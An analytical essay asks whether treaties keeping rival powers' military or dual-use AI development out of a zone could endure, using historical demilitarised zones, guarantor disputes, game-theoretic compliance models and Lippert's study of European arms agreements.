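# Can agreements that bar a zone from military or dual-use AI development by rival powers endure?

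## What a demilitarised zone is, and what a ban on AI development would add

A demilitarised zone is a territory in which states have agreed to keep no permanent military forces or installations. The practice dates to antiquity, when victors made the defeated side pull down its fortifications and stay out of certain areas. Since the nineteenth century, states have also created such zones by treaty, often with competing great powers among the signatories, to prevent wars over or in an island, a strait or a border strip. Some of these arrangements have outlasted the empires that signed them, while others lasted about ten years.

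Two powers that each fear the other's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) might both gain from a similar zone between them, kept free of military AI work and of civilian AI work that could be put to military use. No known treaty creates one. The United States and China have reached some understandings on AI, and a draft treaty on superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at nearly everything) would restrain development worldwide, but neither bars both rivals from AI development in a particular territory. The evidence on whether such an agreement could last therefore comes mostly from older zones, which differ a good deal in what they forbid.

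### Demilitarised, neutralised, neutral

Until the First World War, diplomats generally used "demilitarisation" and "neutralisation" interchangeably, and people still confuse them. *Territorial Disarmament in Northern Europe* (Chillaud 2006) distinguishes the two.

Demilitarisation is a duty to keep permanent military forces and installations out of a territory, especially in peacetime. The best-known example is the four-kilometre-wide strip that has separated North and South Korea since the armistice of 1953. The scope of the duty depends on the treaty. The 1947 peace treaty between the Allied powers and Italy banned bases, fortifications, the stationing of units even temporarily, military training and the production of war material in the demilitarised areas. It allowed limited numbers of police, armed with weapons that one person can carry. Of these terms, the ban on production comes closest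 to a ban on developing a technology, because it covers what people make in a place as well as what they station there.

Neutralisation is a duty, under an international agreement, to keep a territory outside war. Luxembourg took on this status by treaty in May 1867. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Earl of Derby, then prime minister, told the House of Lords that under the treaty the powers would acknowledge the duchy's neutrality, the Prussian garrison would leave with its artillery, and the fortress would be demolished and not rebuilt.

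A territory can be demilitarised without being neutralised. Chillaud points out that demilitarisation alone does not necessarily take away a belligerent's legal right to use the territory once war begins. Åland, a Finnish archipelago in the Baltic, was demilitarised in 1856 but not neutralised until 1921, according to Hannikainen's *The Continued Validity of the Demilitarised and Neutralised Status* (1994).

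Permanent neutrality obliges a whole state to stay out of all wars except in its own defence, and other powers usually recognise it. Switzerland is the standard case. *Neutrality* (2026), by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), lists its main duties as taking no part in wars, giving neither side military support, letting neither side use Swiss territory, and treating both alike in the private export of military equipment. These duties do not require disarmament. A neutral state must be able to defend its neutrality, according to the FDFA's *Neutrality and security policy* (2026), which is why Switzerland keeps an army. The law of neutrality also does not settle every detail of policy. In September 2026 Swiss voters rejected, by 70 per cent to 30, a stricter version of neutrality that would have limited security cooperation with other states and barred most sanctions against countries at war.

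Iceland, by contrast, has no army, but it joined NATO, the Western military alliance, in 1949 and agreed to an American base in 1951. It was therefore unarmed but neither demilitarised nor neutral, a status Chillaud suggests calling "non-armament". When Finland joined NATO, Åland became a neutralised archipelago inside an allied state. Both Finland and the alliance accepted this arrangement, according to nordics.info's *The Legal Basis of Åland's Demilitarization and Neutralization*.

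Labels are therefore a poor guide to what the parties have promised. In 1920 Norway agreed to allow no naval bases or fortifications on Svalbard, its Arctic archipelago, and no use of the islands for "warlike purposes". *Aspects regarding the Svalbard demilitarisation* (Gustafsson, 2018) found that scholars commonly call this demilitarisation, though one considers it only partial, and that the Norwegian government avoids the word. In Panama, "neutral" means that the canal must remain open to peaceful transit by the ships of all nations, in war as in peace, under the *Treaty concerning the Permanent Neutrality and Operation of the Panama Canal* (1977). Two rivals could likewise make a territory neutral for AI by giving both of them equal access, but that would have almost nothing in common with mutual exclusion, the arrangement at issue here, in which both agree to stay out.

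A demilitarised zone also has to be set up by agreement. During the Cold War, Denmark and Norway each decided to allow no nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime, and either could have reversed its decision at any time. In 1995, Norway dropped a similar restraint on NATO exercises in its far north. A party to a treaty is less free to leave, although some treaties include a withdrawal clause.

### What a guarantor promises

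A guarantor is a state that commits to respect a zone's status and, in some treaties, to uphold it against others. These commitments are very different, and governments have signed treaties without agreeing on which one they had made.

Some neutral territories had no guarantor. Graham (1927) notes in *Neutralization as a Movement in International Law* that the United States, Britain and Germany declared Samoa neutral in 1889 but did not guarantee its neutrality or independence. Ten years later they partitioned the islands. Where guarantees existed, their coverage varied. In 1815 the great powers recognised Switzerland's neutrality but guaranteed only its territorial integrity. For Luxembourg, they guaranteed only its neutrality.

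That guarantee caused a quarrel within two months. In Britain's first draft, the powers would "engage to respect" Luxembourg's neutrality. Prussia wanted more, and the conference added a "collective guarantee". In July 1867 Lord Houghton asked the government what those words obliged Britain to do. Derby's answer, in Hansard, distinguished a collective guarantee from a several one, under which each guarantor must do its utmost on its own to enforce the status. Under a collective guarantee the guarantors are bound together, and if they disagree, none of them has to act alone. Each must still keep its own troops out, and may treat a violation as grounds for war but is not obliged to.

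Houghton objected that the treaty was meant to restrain only states that had signed it. If a breach by one signatory released all the others, the guarantee would lapse in the case they had written it for.

Derby had good evidence for his reading of the words. In March 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, seven powers each promised to respect the independence and territory of the Ottoman Empire, and guaranteed this "in common". Fifteen days later three of them, Britain, Austria and France, signed a second treaty, in which they guaranteed the same thing "jointly and severally" and agreed to treat any breach as a cause for war. The second treaty would have been pointless if the first had already bound each power to fight. Derby was therefore right about the wording, but this doesn't answer Houghton's complaint that such a guarantee is weakest against the power most likely to break it. Earl Russell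 said in the same debate that people in Prussia were already saying it was no use to sign a treaty with England.

Belgium had the stronger kind of guarantee. Sir Henry Bulwer reminded the House of Commons in 1870 (also in Hansard) that each power had bound itself separately, so if three of them failed in their duty, the rest would still have to do theirs. But such wording did not determine how governments behaved. By Derby's account, five powers had separately bound themselves in 1831 to uphold the settlement between Belgium and Holland. When Belgium called on them a year later to enforce it, France and Britain sent forces, while Prussia, Russia and Austria declined.

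The same ambiguity appears in more recent agreements. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil and sought binding guarantees in return. It received "assurances" from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, including that they would take any aggression to the UN Security Council. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), the United States maintained after Russia's 2014 invasion that the document was a statement of political intent and did not require it to intervene. USIP gives little legal weight to the choice between "assurance" and "guarantee" alone, and looks instead for evidence that the signatories meant to bind themselves.

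### What "AI development in a zone" could mean

Most of today's prominent AI systems are built on a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers and a program that uses them. Engineers produce these numbers through training. They feed the program enormous amounts of text, images or other data, measure how far its output is from the target, and have the computer repeatedly make small adjustments to the numbers to reduce the error. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

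Running a model means giving it a question or a sensor reading after it has been trained and getting an answer back. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the processing power, or compute, that training took. A small model can run on a laptop, but a service with millions of users needs a large number of chips just to run its model. Most compute sits in data centres, which are warehouses full of AI chips, and the industry usually measures a data centre's size by the electricity it draws, in megawatts. Much of this equipment is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The chips that train a model to read X-rays can train another to pick out vehicles in satellite pictures.

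A treaty against "AI development" in a territory could bar four things there: AI chips and data centres, training runs, any AI work by a rival's companies or armed forces, or the use of models, including those trained abroad.

A ban on equipment is most like the old treaty clauses on forts. A large data centre is easy to see, cannot easily be moved and needs a heavy power supply, so the parties can argue about megawatts without having to argue about anyone's intentions. However, the ban would cover a hospital's chips as well as an air force's.

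If the treaty barred only training, the territory could still host a data centre that ran finished models for banks or weather forecasters. But the same chips often do both jobs, so the difference lies in the software and in what the operator is doing at the time. The 1947 clause on war material is a fair precedent for this kind of ban, but tanks have to leave a factory by road or sea, while a trained model is a file that its makers can copy abroad before anyone objects.

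Barring a rival's organisations follows the old practice of keeping out foreign troops, but it is hard to decide which organisations are present. An engineer who works for a company in one of the rival states can live in the zone and work remotely on a data centre thousands of kilometres away. The same company can also rent chips in the zone through a local firm without sending any staff. A clause would need to mention both staff and chips to cover these cases.

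A ban on use would be the broadest and the hardest to reconcile with ordinary life, because anyone with a phone can query a model that runs on another continent. To prevent this, the host (the state or authority that governs the zone) would have to cut residents off from software they use at work, and a government seems unlikely to agree to that. A workable clause would probably cover only military use, much as the parties to the Svalbard Treaty ruled out warlike purposes but allowed mining and fishing.

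A tank can affect a territory only from inside it or close by, because its gun reaches a few kilometres and it needs fuel and a crew. An army that wants to hold a road with tanks has to put them on the road. Keeping tanks out therefore protects the inhabitants from them for at least as long as it would take to drive the tanks in. An AI model does not have to be near the territory it affects. Its makers can train it on one continent, run it on another, and send only the output into the zone, such as a list of targets or code for breaking into the harbour's computers. They can also send the model itself as a file and run it on any sufficiently powerful machine already there.

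Location matters less for AI development than for conventional forces, but the difference is one of degree. Long-range missiles had already weakened the link between place and threat, and some military AI needs hardware on the spot, since a drone that steers itself without a radio link has to carry its own chips. Otherwise, a territory offers an AI developer roughly what it would offer an aluminium smelter, which is cheap electricity and land, plus good cable connections and perhaps lenient laws.

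A power that can find electricity and land elsewhere gives up little by staying out of the zone, so its promise is easy to keep. But its absence also gives its rival little protection. A place's denial value is what a state gains from its rival not having it, as distinct from what the state would gain by using the place itself. Denial value can be enormous for a fortress at the mouth of a strait, but it may be close to nothing for a data centre that the rival could build somewhere else. A state has little reason to run risks to defend a ban that brings it so little.

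### An invented island

No real agreement of this kind exists, so the example here is invented, including its 10-megawatt limit. An island with its own government, the host, lies between two rival powers, A and B, which have both signed a treaty as guarantors. The treaty contains one rule in three parts. Nobody may operate an AI data centre above 10 megawatts on the island, nobody may do military AI work there, and no company or other organisation of A or B may do any AI work there, including civilian work.

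Ten megawatts is small by industry standards, since the largest sites draw hundreds. A leading AI chip of 2023 needed about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 10 megawatts would power roughly 7,000 of them. The host's own firms could therefore run a fair-sized data centre for civilian purposes and train a modest model in it. A university from B could not open an AI laboratory on the island, even to study crop disease. Islanders could still use chatbots that run in A or B, because the rule covers work done on the island and bars only military use of foreign models.

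The rule has gaps, as a real one would. It would allow two 9-megawatt halls side by side. It also leaves "military" undefined, so the parties could disagree even about whether it covers the coastguard's software for recognising ships.

A and B both promise to keep out of the island. It is harder to settle what each owes if the other comes in, because that depends on the number of guarantors. Luxembourg had more than two, so a collective guarantee could at least in principle bring the others together against one offender. On the island, a breach by A leaves only B to act. A several guarantee, which binds each guarantor individually, would oblige B to confront A by itself, the kind of duty that Derby refused to accept for Britain. Without such a guarantee, B would still be free to protest, press A to withdraw, or send its own engineers to the island.

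## The case that rival guarantors will break the agreement

If A moved a military AI team onto the invented island, B could not appeal to a higher authority with the power to remove it. Courts can enforce a contract between firms, but no such authority stands above two great powers, and any power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council can veto enforcement measures against itself. Only the prospect of losing the other's cooperation can therefore hold a guarantor to its promise. Sceptics of arms control conclude that the promise binds only while a guarantor would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and they doubt that this will be true for long between powers that fear each other.

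### Rivalry comes before the treaty

One of the leading sceptics was the late Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the US government. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray 2026), he wrote that states which can imagine fighting each other "naturally and responsibly" seek a favourable balance of military power. He thought American negotiators had come to see the arms race as a system with its own dynamics, which they could control with little reference to politics. In his view, the military rivalry came from a partly geopolitical and partly ideological antagonism between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limits on weapons did not address.

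Ten years later, in *House of Cards*, Gray called the result the Arms Control Paradox: the more two nations want to fight each other, the less interest they have in arms control. Bauer puts it more briefly in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, where arms control is "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, gives examples in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025). The United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France. It would need one with China and Russia, but he believes that both want to displace it as the leading power and so don't want to preserve the stability that Washington hopes to get from a treaty.

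Such rivals may still sign, though perhaps for reasons that will not last. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. According to Trachtenberg, American officials thought this meant both sides accepted being vulnerable, while Moscow was really trying to hold back American progress in a field where the Soviets lagged. Gray, too, thought the treaty served Soviet purposes by closing off a competition in high technology. A ban on AI work in a zone could likewise attract the power that was behind. If the zone mattered at all, the ban would give that power time to catch up, and it would have less use for the ban once it had.

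Even a power that joins the agreement in good faith will watch what its rival gains from it. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, describes great powers as long-term competitors, each worried about its position relative to the other. A state that sees itself falling behind may leave an agreement even when everyone is complying with it. B could therefore withdraw from the island treaty because of A's data centres at home, even if A had kept its AI development off the island.

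Fred Tanner studied a different kind of case, the limits on arms that follow a war. In a passage that Lippert quotes from *Postwar Arms Control* (1993), Tanner wrote that after wars with a clear winner "the chances for lasting arms agreements are almost nil". One of Tanner's reasons was that the parties have no shared idea of what such a settlement should look like, so they start from scratch each time. They also focus more on ending the war than on what comes after it. Lippert suspects that Tanner generalised from too few cases. Tanner's judgement also concerns terms that a victor can dictate, but A and B would sign as equals, so it would apply to them only if one had signed under pressure and later recovered its strength.

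Gray's paradox is too simple, because Washington and Moscow signed many arms treaties while each regarded the other as its main enemy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* adds that working on restraint can itself help improve political relations. If so, Gray was right that political relations affect arms control but overlooked the reverse effect, and a treaty between enemies may be worth trying. The treaty would still need something to hold it together until relations improved.

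### When keeping the promise pays

Political scientists often treat this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but in any single round each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. The prospect of further rounds can deter cheating because the other player can retaliate. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) explains that for this to work, the benefits a cheat would lose through retaliation must outweigh what it would gain by cheating, so a larger gain requires a threat of greater retaliation.

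Suppose A is deciding whether to run a secret military AI laboratory on the island. While both powers comply, the treaty is worth c to A in each period (say, a year). If A cheats, it gets a larger amount, g, in each period until B responds. The agreement then collapses for good, and A gets only p per period, which is less than c. The detection delay, k, is the number of periods B takes to learn of the violation and respond. A also discounts the future, valuing a benefit in the next period at d times the same benefit now, where d is between 0 and 1.

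Cheating brings A an extra g − c in each of the first k periods and costs it c − p in every period after that. To compare the two, A has to weigh the near future against the more distant one. If all periods from now on have a combined weight of 1, the periods after the first k have a weight of d^k, because each period of waiting multiplies the weight of everything that follows by d. The first k periods have the rest, 1 − d^k. Compliance pays if the weighted loss is at least as large as the weighted gain:

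d^k × (c − p) ≥ (1 − d^k) × (g − c)

Collecting the d^k terms on one side gives:

d^k ≥ (g − c) / (g − p)

The left side is the share of A's future that remains when the punishment starts. The right side is A's extra gain from cheating, divided by the gap between its best and worst results.

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured what such a zone would be worth to either power. In every row, compliance is worth 3 per period and d is 0.9.

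| Case | g | p | (g − c) / (g − p) | Longest delay at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain from cheating | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Large gain | 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 periods |
| Modest gain, heavier punishment | 5 | −1 | 0.33 | 10 periods |
| Modest gain, part of which A keeps | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 periods |

With a modest gain, the ratio is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. A would keep the treaty if B needed six years to detect a violation and respond, but not if B needed seven, since 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53 and to the seventh about 0.48. With a gain of 9, the ratio rises to 0.75, and A would comply only if B responded within two years, which would be ample time for A to train a large AI model.

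The formula can also account for the fear of a rival's gains. If A's progress elsewhere cuts the treaty's value to B from 3 per period to 2, then B, facing the modest gain, would do better to cheat once A's delay exceeded two periods.

A small gain from cheating helps a treaty last only if it is small compared with the loss from collapse. Rivals may gain little by cheating over a fairly unimportant island, but they may also lose little if the treaty collapses. If c, g and p all shrink in the same proportion, the ratio stays the same and so does the longest tolerable delay.

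The parties can try to increase that loss. Downs points out that the punishment can differ in kind from the offence: a state can answer overfishing by imposing a fine, withdrawing diplomats or halting talks on another subject. Andrew Novo, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA about a possible peace in Ukraine, recommends sanctions that return automatically after a breach and economic relief that depends on compliance. In the third row of the table, such measures leave A worse off than if there had been no treaty, and the tolerable delay grows from six periods to ten.

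But the guarantors would have to write these penalties themselves. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still break the rules if they one day want to please an industry at home. Britain showed a similar wish to keep its options open in 1867, when it insisted that its guarantee of Luxembourg did not oblige it to act alone.

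### Why a good record may mislead

States keep most of their treaties most of the time, usually without the threat of punishment. Some scholars, whom Downs and colleagues call the "managerial school", take this as a reason for optimism. Two of them, Abram and Antonia Chayes, argue that breaches usually happen because the wording is unclear, a government lacks the means to comply, or social and economic conditions change, and rarely because a state is deliberately defiant. They therefore recommend that the parties consult, clarify the rules and let each other see what they are doing. They think retaliation can easily set off more retaliation and do more damage than a minor breach.

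Downs and colleagues answer that governments may comply with treaties because they choose ones that require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after the district cuts its rehearsals. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its record doesn't show that rehearsals are a waste of money. The relevant measure is what they call the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) between the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

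Downs and his co-authors illustrate the effect of an agreement's depth with a model of two states whose tariffs stand at 100 per cent. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to secure a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot secure more than about 37 per cent. In a later article, Downs reports a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of a set of environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement. The correlation does not prove that enforcement made the deeper agreements work, but it is hard to explain if enforcement is irrelevant.

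Downs and colleagues admit exceptions. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without providing for punishment, although the cuts may look deeper than they were because they are usually compared with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer exists. They also grant that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more compliance than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Their argument therefore allows a demanding treaty to survive without strong penalties if the parties stop wanting what it forbids, but it gives A and B no way to bring about that change.

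Rival powers would probably comply with an AI ban on an island where neither had planned to build anything, but their compliance would be little evidence of how well a ban would hold at a site they both wanted.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, required real sacrifices, and the signatories cheated. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons where the treaty allowed 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The American carriers count against Trachtenberg's claim that the United States habitually complies while its opponents cheat. Japan had also promised not to fortify the Pacific islands it held under League of Nations mandates, but the treaty did not define "fortification" or "naval base".

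The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. This matters because the delay in the formula runs until B responds, not just until B finds out. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which Gray co-founded, suggests that one cause of such inaction is that officials who value the arms control process for its own sake are reluctant to call out violations, and keep to the agreement themselves to protect it. A government may also decide that the offence is not worth a confrontation, as France did when German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936. If A built two 9-megawatt halls side by side on the island and then a third, ending the whole treaty might never seem a reasonable response to B.

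Responding too quickly would also cause problems. Downs notes that states often have different information about whether a violation occurred and how serious it was. The formula assumes that a violation ends the agreement for good, so an honest mistake about a civilian data centre could destroy a treaty that both sides were keeping.

### A gain that outlasts the punishment

So far, once the other side responded, the violator has always ended up worse off than if it had complied. Sceptics argue that a large enough gain changes this. In war, a quick victory can leave nobody able to punish the winner, which is roughly what Germany hoped for when it marched through Belgium in 1914. Lippert quotes Downs, Rocke and Barsoom making the same point, that what a state stands to win or lose in a war can outweigh everything it would get from years of cooperating.

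A milder version of the problem could arise with AI. If A trains a model in a hidden hall on the island and copies it home, B can have the hall closed but cannot take the model back. In the last row of the table, keeping the model leaves A with 2 per period instead of 1, and the longest tolerable delay falls from six periods to three. If A kept enough to have 3 or more per period, it would be at least as well off after B's response as it was under the treaty. The ratio would then be 1 or higher. Since d^k is below 1 after any delay, A would do better by violating the treaty however quickly B responded, so B would have to stop the violation before A gained anything from it.

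*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), discusses whether advanced AI could bring a gain of this kind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of important tasks. Of the contributors, Miles Brundage comes closest to the sceptics' view. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that this belief could be dangerous even if false, because leaders act on what they expect the technology to do. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period before AGI arrives, in which each side would know little about the other's progress and could easily misjudge it.

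James Fearon disputes that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of those launched in return. It could not test either operation under real conditions. The opponent could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

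This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI leader could do whatever it liked, but it only partly addresses the problem of punishment. B would hardly start a nuclear war over a laboratory on an island. It would more plausibly impose sanctions, end other forms of cooperation or build its own laboratory, and a country with an enormous economic lead could tolerate all of these. A has no incentive to comply once it would do as well after these penalties as under the treaty, even if it is still vulnerable to B's missiles.

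The most direct reply to the sceptics is that most violations bring no decisive gain, which is true, but a violator can find the gamble worthwhile without being certain of one. A hidden hall on the island might give A a somewhat better model for recognising targets, or a few months' lead in some military application. B could respond in kind, and A would lose the benefits of the agreement, as in the first row of the table. But suppose that A also has a small chance of a success that would leave it with 9 per period for good, whatever B did, and otherwise falls back to 1. If the gain before B responds is 5 and the delay is one period, A should still comply unless it puts the chance of success above about 22 per cent. If the delay is six periods, a chance of just over 3 per cent is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

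The argument therefore depends on how much a site in the zone would add to A's chance of a decisive lead. It is stronger against a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would cover the places where such a lead is most likely to arise, than against a ban on one island. If A thought it was close to a decisive lead, it could do the remaining work at home, where the island treaty would not apply. It would have reason to use the island only if it were short of electricity or chips at home, or thought that B was watching A's domestic data centres more closely than the island.

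## The case that rivals can leave a place alone, and the record behind it

Some places give neither rival a reason to break a treaty. A rock beside a shipping lane may be expensive to garrison and of little use to either of two rival navies, yet neither would want the other's guns on it. Both governments want the rock to stay empty, and a treaty can give them that without the cost of a garrison. The sceptics' argument leaves out such places because it assumes that each power would like to use the island if it could do so unopposed. In the formula for cheating, a power that breaks the treaty does better, for a while, than one that keeps it.

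### When a place is worth more empty

Lippert takes this idea from a 1975 article by the economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory. A state may not need an area for its own security but still be threatened if a rival holds it. This is a case of the security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make another less safe, the other responds, and both can end up worse off. If each state moves into the area only to keep the other out, both benefit from an agreement to stay away.

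The invented island can show when this works. Suppose electricity and land are a little cheaper at home, so a site on the island would leave either power worse off by 1. Suppose also that the island has a high denial value. A loses 6 if B has a site there and A does not, perhaps because B could use it to direct drones over the strait. If both have sites there, each loses 4, since its own site offsets part of the threat from the other's. The numbers are again illustrative.

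| | B stays out | B moves in |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B −1 |
| A moves in | A −1, B −6 | A −4, B −4 |

If B stays out, A should stay out too, because 0 is better than −1. Neither power gains by cheating, so the agreement needs no threat of punishment. But if B moves in, A does better to follow (−4) than to stay out (−6). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, in which either both powers stay off the island or both move in. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

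Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will move in. If A stays out, its expected payoff is −6q. If it moves in, its expected payoff is −1 × (1 − q) − 4q, or −1 − 3q. Staying out is better when −6q is greater than −1 − 3q, which is true when q is below one third. So A would leave the island alone unless it thought B had at least a one in three chance of moving in.

A high denial value makes both powers want the island empty, but it also makes each more afraid that the other will move in. If A would lose 12 instead of 6 when B was there alone, and nothing else changed, A should move in if it thought the chance of B coming was above one in nine. In such a case, the treaty is mainly needed to assure each power that the other is staying away. A clear public promise and some way of checking it may be enough.

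A's fear that B will move in matters less if A can safely wait. Suppose A would see B's first shipment of chips arrive and could have its own site running by the time B's was ready. A would then have no reason to move in on suspicion alone. B would know that A would follow it in, so B would be choosing between a payoff of 0 for staying out and −4 for moving in.

This depends on the island being of little use. Suppose a new power station makes electricity cheaper there than at home, which raises the value of running a site by 2. A rival that moves in alone now gets 1, and if both move in, each gets −2. A now does better by moving in, whatever B does, since 1 is better than 0 and −2 is better than −6. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so the treaty now needs the threat of retaliation.

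A data centre can go almost anywhere, so for most places that might host one, a power would gain little by using the place or by denying it to a rival. A treaty over such a place would be easy to keep but would hardly matter. A territory with far more spare electricity than a rival could find elsewhere would be well worth denying to that rival, but both powers would then want to use it.

The conditions that favour a lasting agreement are most likely to occur together beside a strait or a border. The AI there would run on drones, sensors and missile batteries, which have to be near their targets. Keeping a rival out would be valuable mainly because it would keep out those weapons, and the ban would serve much the same purpose as an old ban on coastal guns.

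### Twenty-two European agreements

Lippert's 2024 study examines how such agreements have fared in practice. He collected 22 agreements on conventional arms in Europe, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements of 2015 on the war in eastern Ukraine. All set legally binding limits on adversaries' forces. He left out export controls, treaties against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and humanitarian bans such as the one on landmines, because they are not meant to stabilise relations between particular rivals.

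Lippert then recorded four conditions for each agreement. Great-power rivalry means that at least two parties were great powers and rivals when they signed the agreement or when it took effect. National limits are numerical caps on a country's total weapons or troops, wherever it keeps them. Demilitarised territory is a narrow area with its own limits or bans. Delegation means handing monitoring or enforcement to a third state or an international body. Lippert scored delegation out of nine, with points for such things as independent staff, inspections and the power to enforce. According to Lippert's online appendix, the 1999 agreement on Kosovo scored seven because it allowed a NATO-led force to act against violations. The Svalbard Treaty, which created no such body, scored one.

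Lippert scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, mainly by how long it worked. Agreements that lasted less than ten years got 0, and those that lasted between ten and twenty got 0.4. Those that lasted longer but then broke down got 0.6. Agreements got 1 if they were still in force, had turned into a similar agreement, or had lapsed because the parties were no longer adversaries. Lippert treated these scores as guidelines, and also considered whether the parties later went to war and what they fought about.

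On this scale, 13 agreements succeeded, four failed and five were partial successes. The failures were the London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the Soviet-Finnish peace of 1940 and Minsk. The partial successes include the Washington Naval Treaty, which expired after 13 years, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which lasted 32 years before the United States withdrew over Russian violations.

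With so few cases, the separate effect of each condition is hard to estimate, especially if some conditions matter only in combination. Lippert therefore used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with a particular result. The researcher groups cases that share the same conditions and checks whether they turned out the same way. Software then compares the groups that had the same result and removes any condition that made no difference. For instance, if agreements with delegation and no rivalry succeeded both with and without national limits, the software removes national limits from that explanation. Each remaining combination is called a path, and several paths can lead to the same result.

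Lippert found three paths to success. Two combine delegation with the absence of great-power rivalry, and they cover agreements such as those on Cyprus and Northern Ireland. Only the third bears on A and B. It combines great-power rivalry and demilitarised territory with no national limits and no delegation. It covers the agreements on Svalbard and Åland, as well as the 1923 Lausanne agreements and the 1936 Montreux Convention on the Turkish Straits, which connect the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. By his scores, every agreement on the three paths was at least mostly a success, but the paths together account for only about half of the success in his data.

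Agreements between rival great powers also failed when they set national limits without demilitarising territory or delegating authority. This pattern covers the London and Anglo-German naval treaties, the INF Treaty and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE).

Of the 22 agreements in Lippert's table of scores, 15 involved rival great powers. Eight of the 11 that included demilitarised territory fully succeeded, while none of the other four did. These counts are tallied from his table, and he does not report them himself.

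There are good reasons to expect a difference. A cap on national forces sets a balance between two militaries, and that balance goes out of date. Lippert points out that states can shift money to weapons the treaty does not cover and that alliances change. The CFE Treaty set ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but the Pact then dissolved and several of its members joined NATO. An agreement to keep forces off an island does not need recalculating when alliances change. It also restricts the parties less, since each can keep as large an army as it likes elsewhere. For that reason, Lippert doubts that such a zone can do much to reduce a rivalry between great powers, who compete over a much wider area.

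Lippert had expected rivals to need an outside body, because he thought they fear cheating more than other states do and a neutral body could assure each that the other was not in the zone. Yet the four agreements on the rivals' path to success gave such a body little or no authority. One explanation may be that each territory had a single government that could apply the rules. According to Lippert, Turkey oversaw the Lausanne agreements in practice and has applied the Montreux Convention meticulously. On the invented island, a competent host that wanted both powers out might likewise do much of the work of an international inspectorate.

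Lippert coded two agreements between Russia and Finland, the Treaty of Tartu (1920) and the peace of 1940, as also having demilitarised territory, no national limits and no delegation, but Finland was not a great power. Tartu was a partial success, and the 1940 peace collapsed within about a year. Perhaps the same terms work better between equals, because each can follow the other into the zone. But two cases involving the same pair of countries are too few to establish this, and the 1940 peace came straight after a war that Finland had lost.

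### How much of the result survives

The count of eight in 11 depends heavily on a few scoring decisions. Lippert treated the peace treaties after the First World War as one agreement and scored it 0.4. The Rhineland, the German border region that those treaties demilitarised, was therefore not scored separately, although it is probably the best-known zone to have failed. As a separate case, it would run from 1919 to 1936 and also score 0.4, which would make the count eight in 12.

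Lippert gave the Lausanne agreements the full score of 1 because the Montreux Convention replaced them, even though their demilitarisation of the Straits ended after 13 years. On duration alone they would have scored 0.4. Montreux also scored 1, so the same waterway counts as two successes. Åland and Svalbard scored 1 as well, despite breaches in wartime.

Montreux may not belong among the demilitarised territories. Lippert coded it as one in his article but not in his online appendix, on the grounds that the convention restricts passing ships and sets no limits on land. The appendix also removes the 2008 peace plan for Georgia from the group, because its terms on withdrawing troops were too vague. Lippert's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2025), repeats the appendix's coding of both.

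The table below shows how these choices change the count for the 15 agreements between rival great powers. All four rows are calculated from Lippert's scores.

| Coding | Full successes with demilitarised territory | Full successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| As in the article | 8 of 11 | 0 of 4 |
| Lausanne, Åland, Svalbard and Montreux count as partial | 4 of 11 | 0 of 4 |
| Montreux and Georgia count as not demilitarised | 6 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
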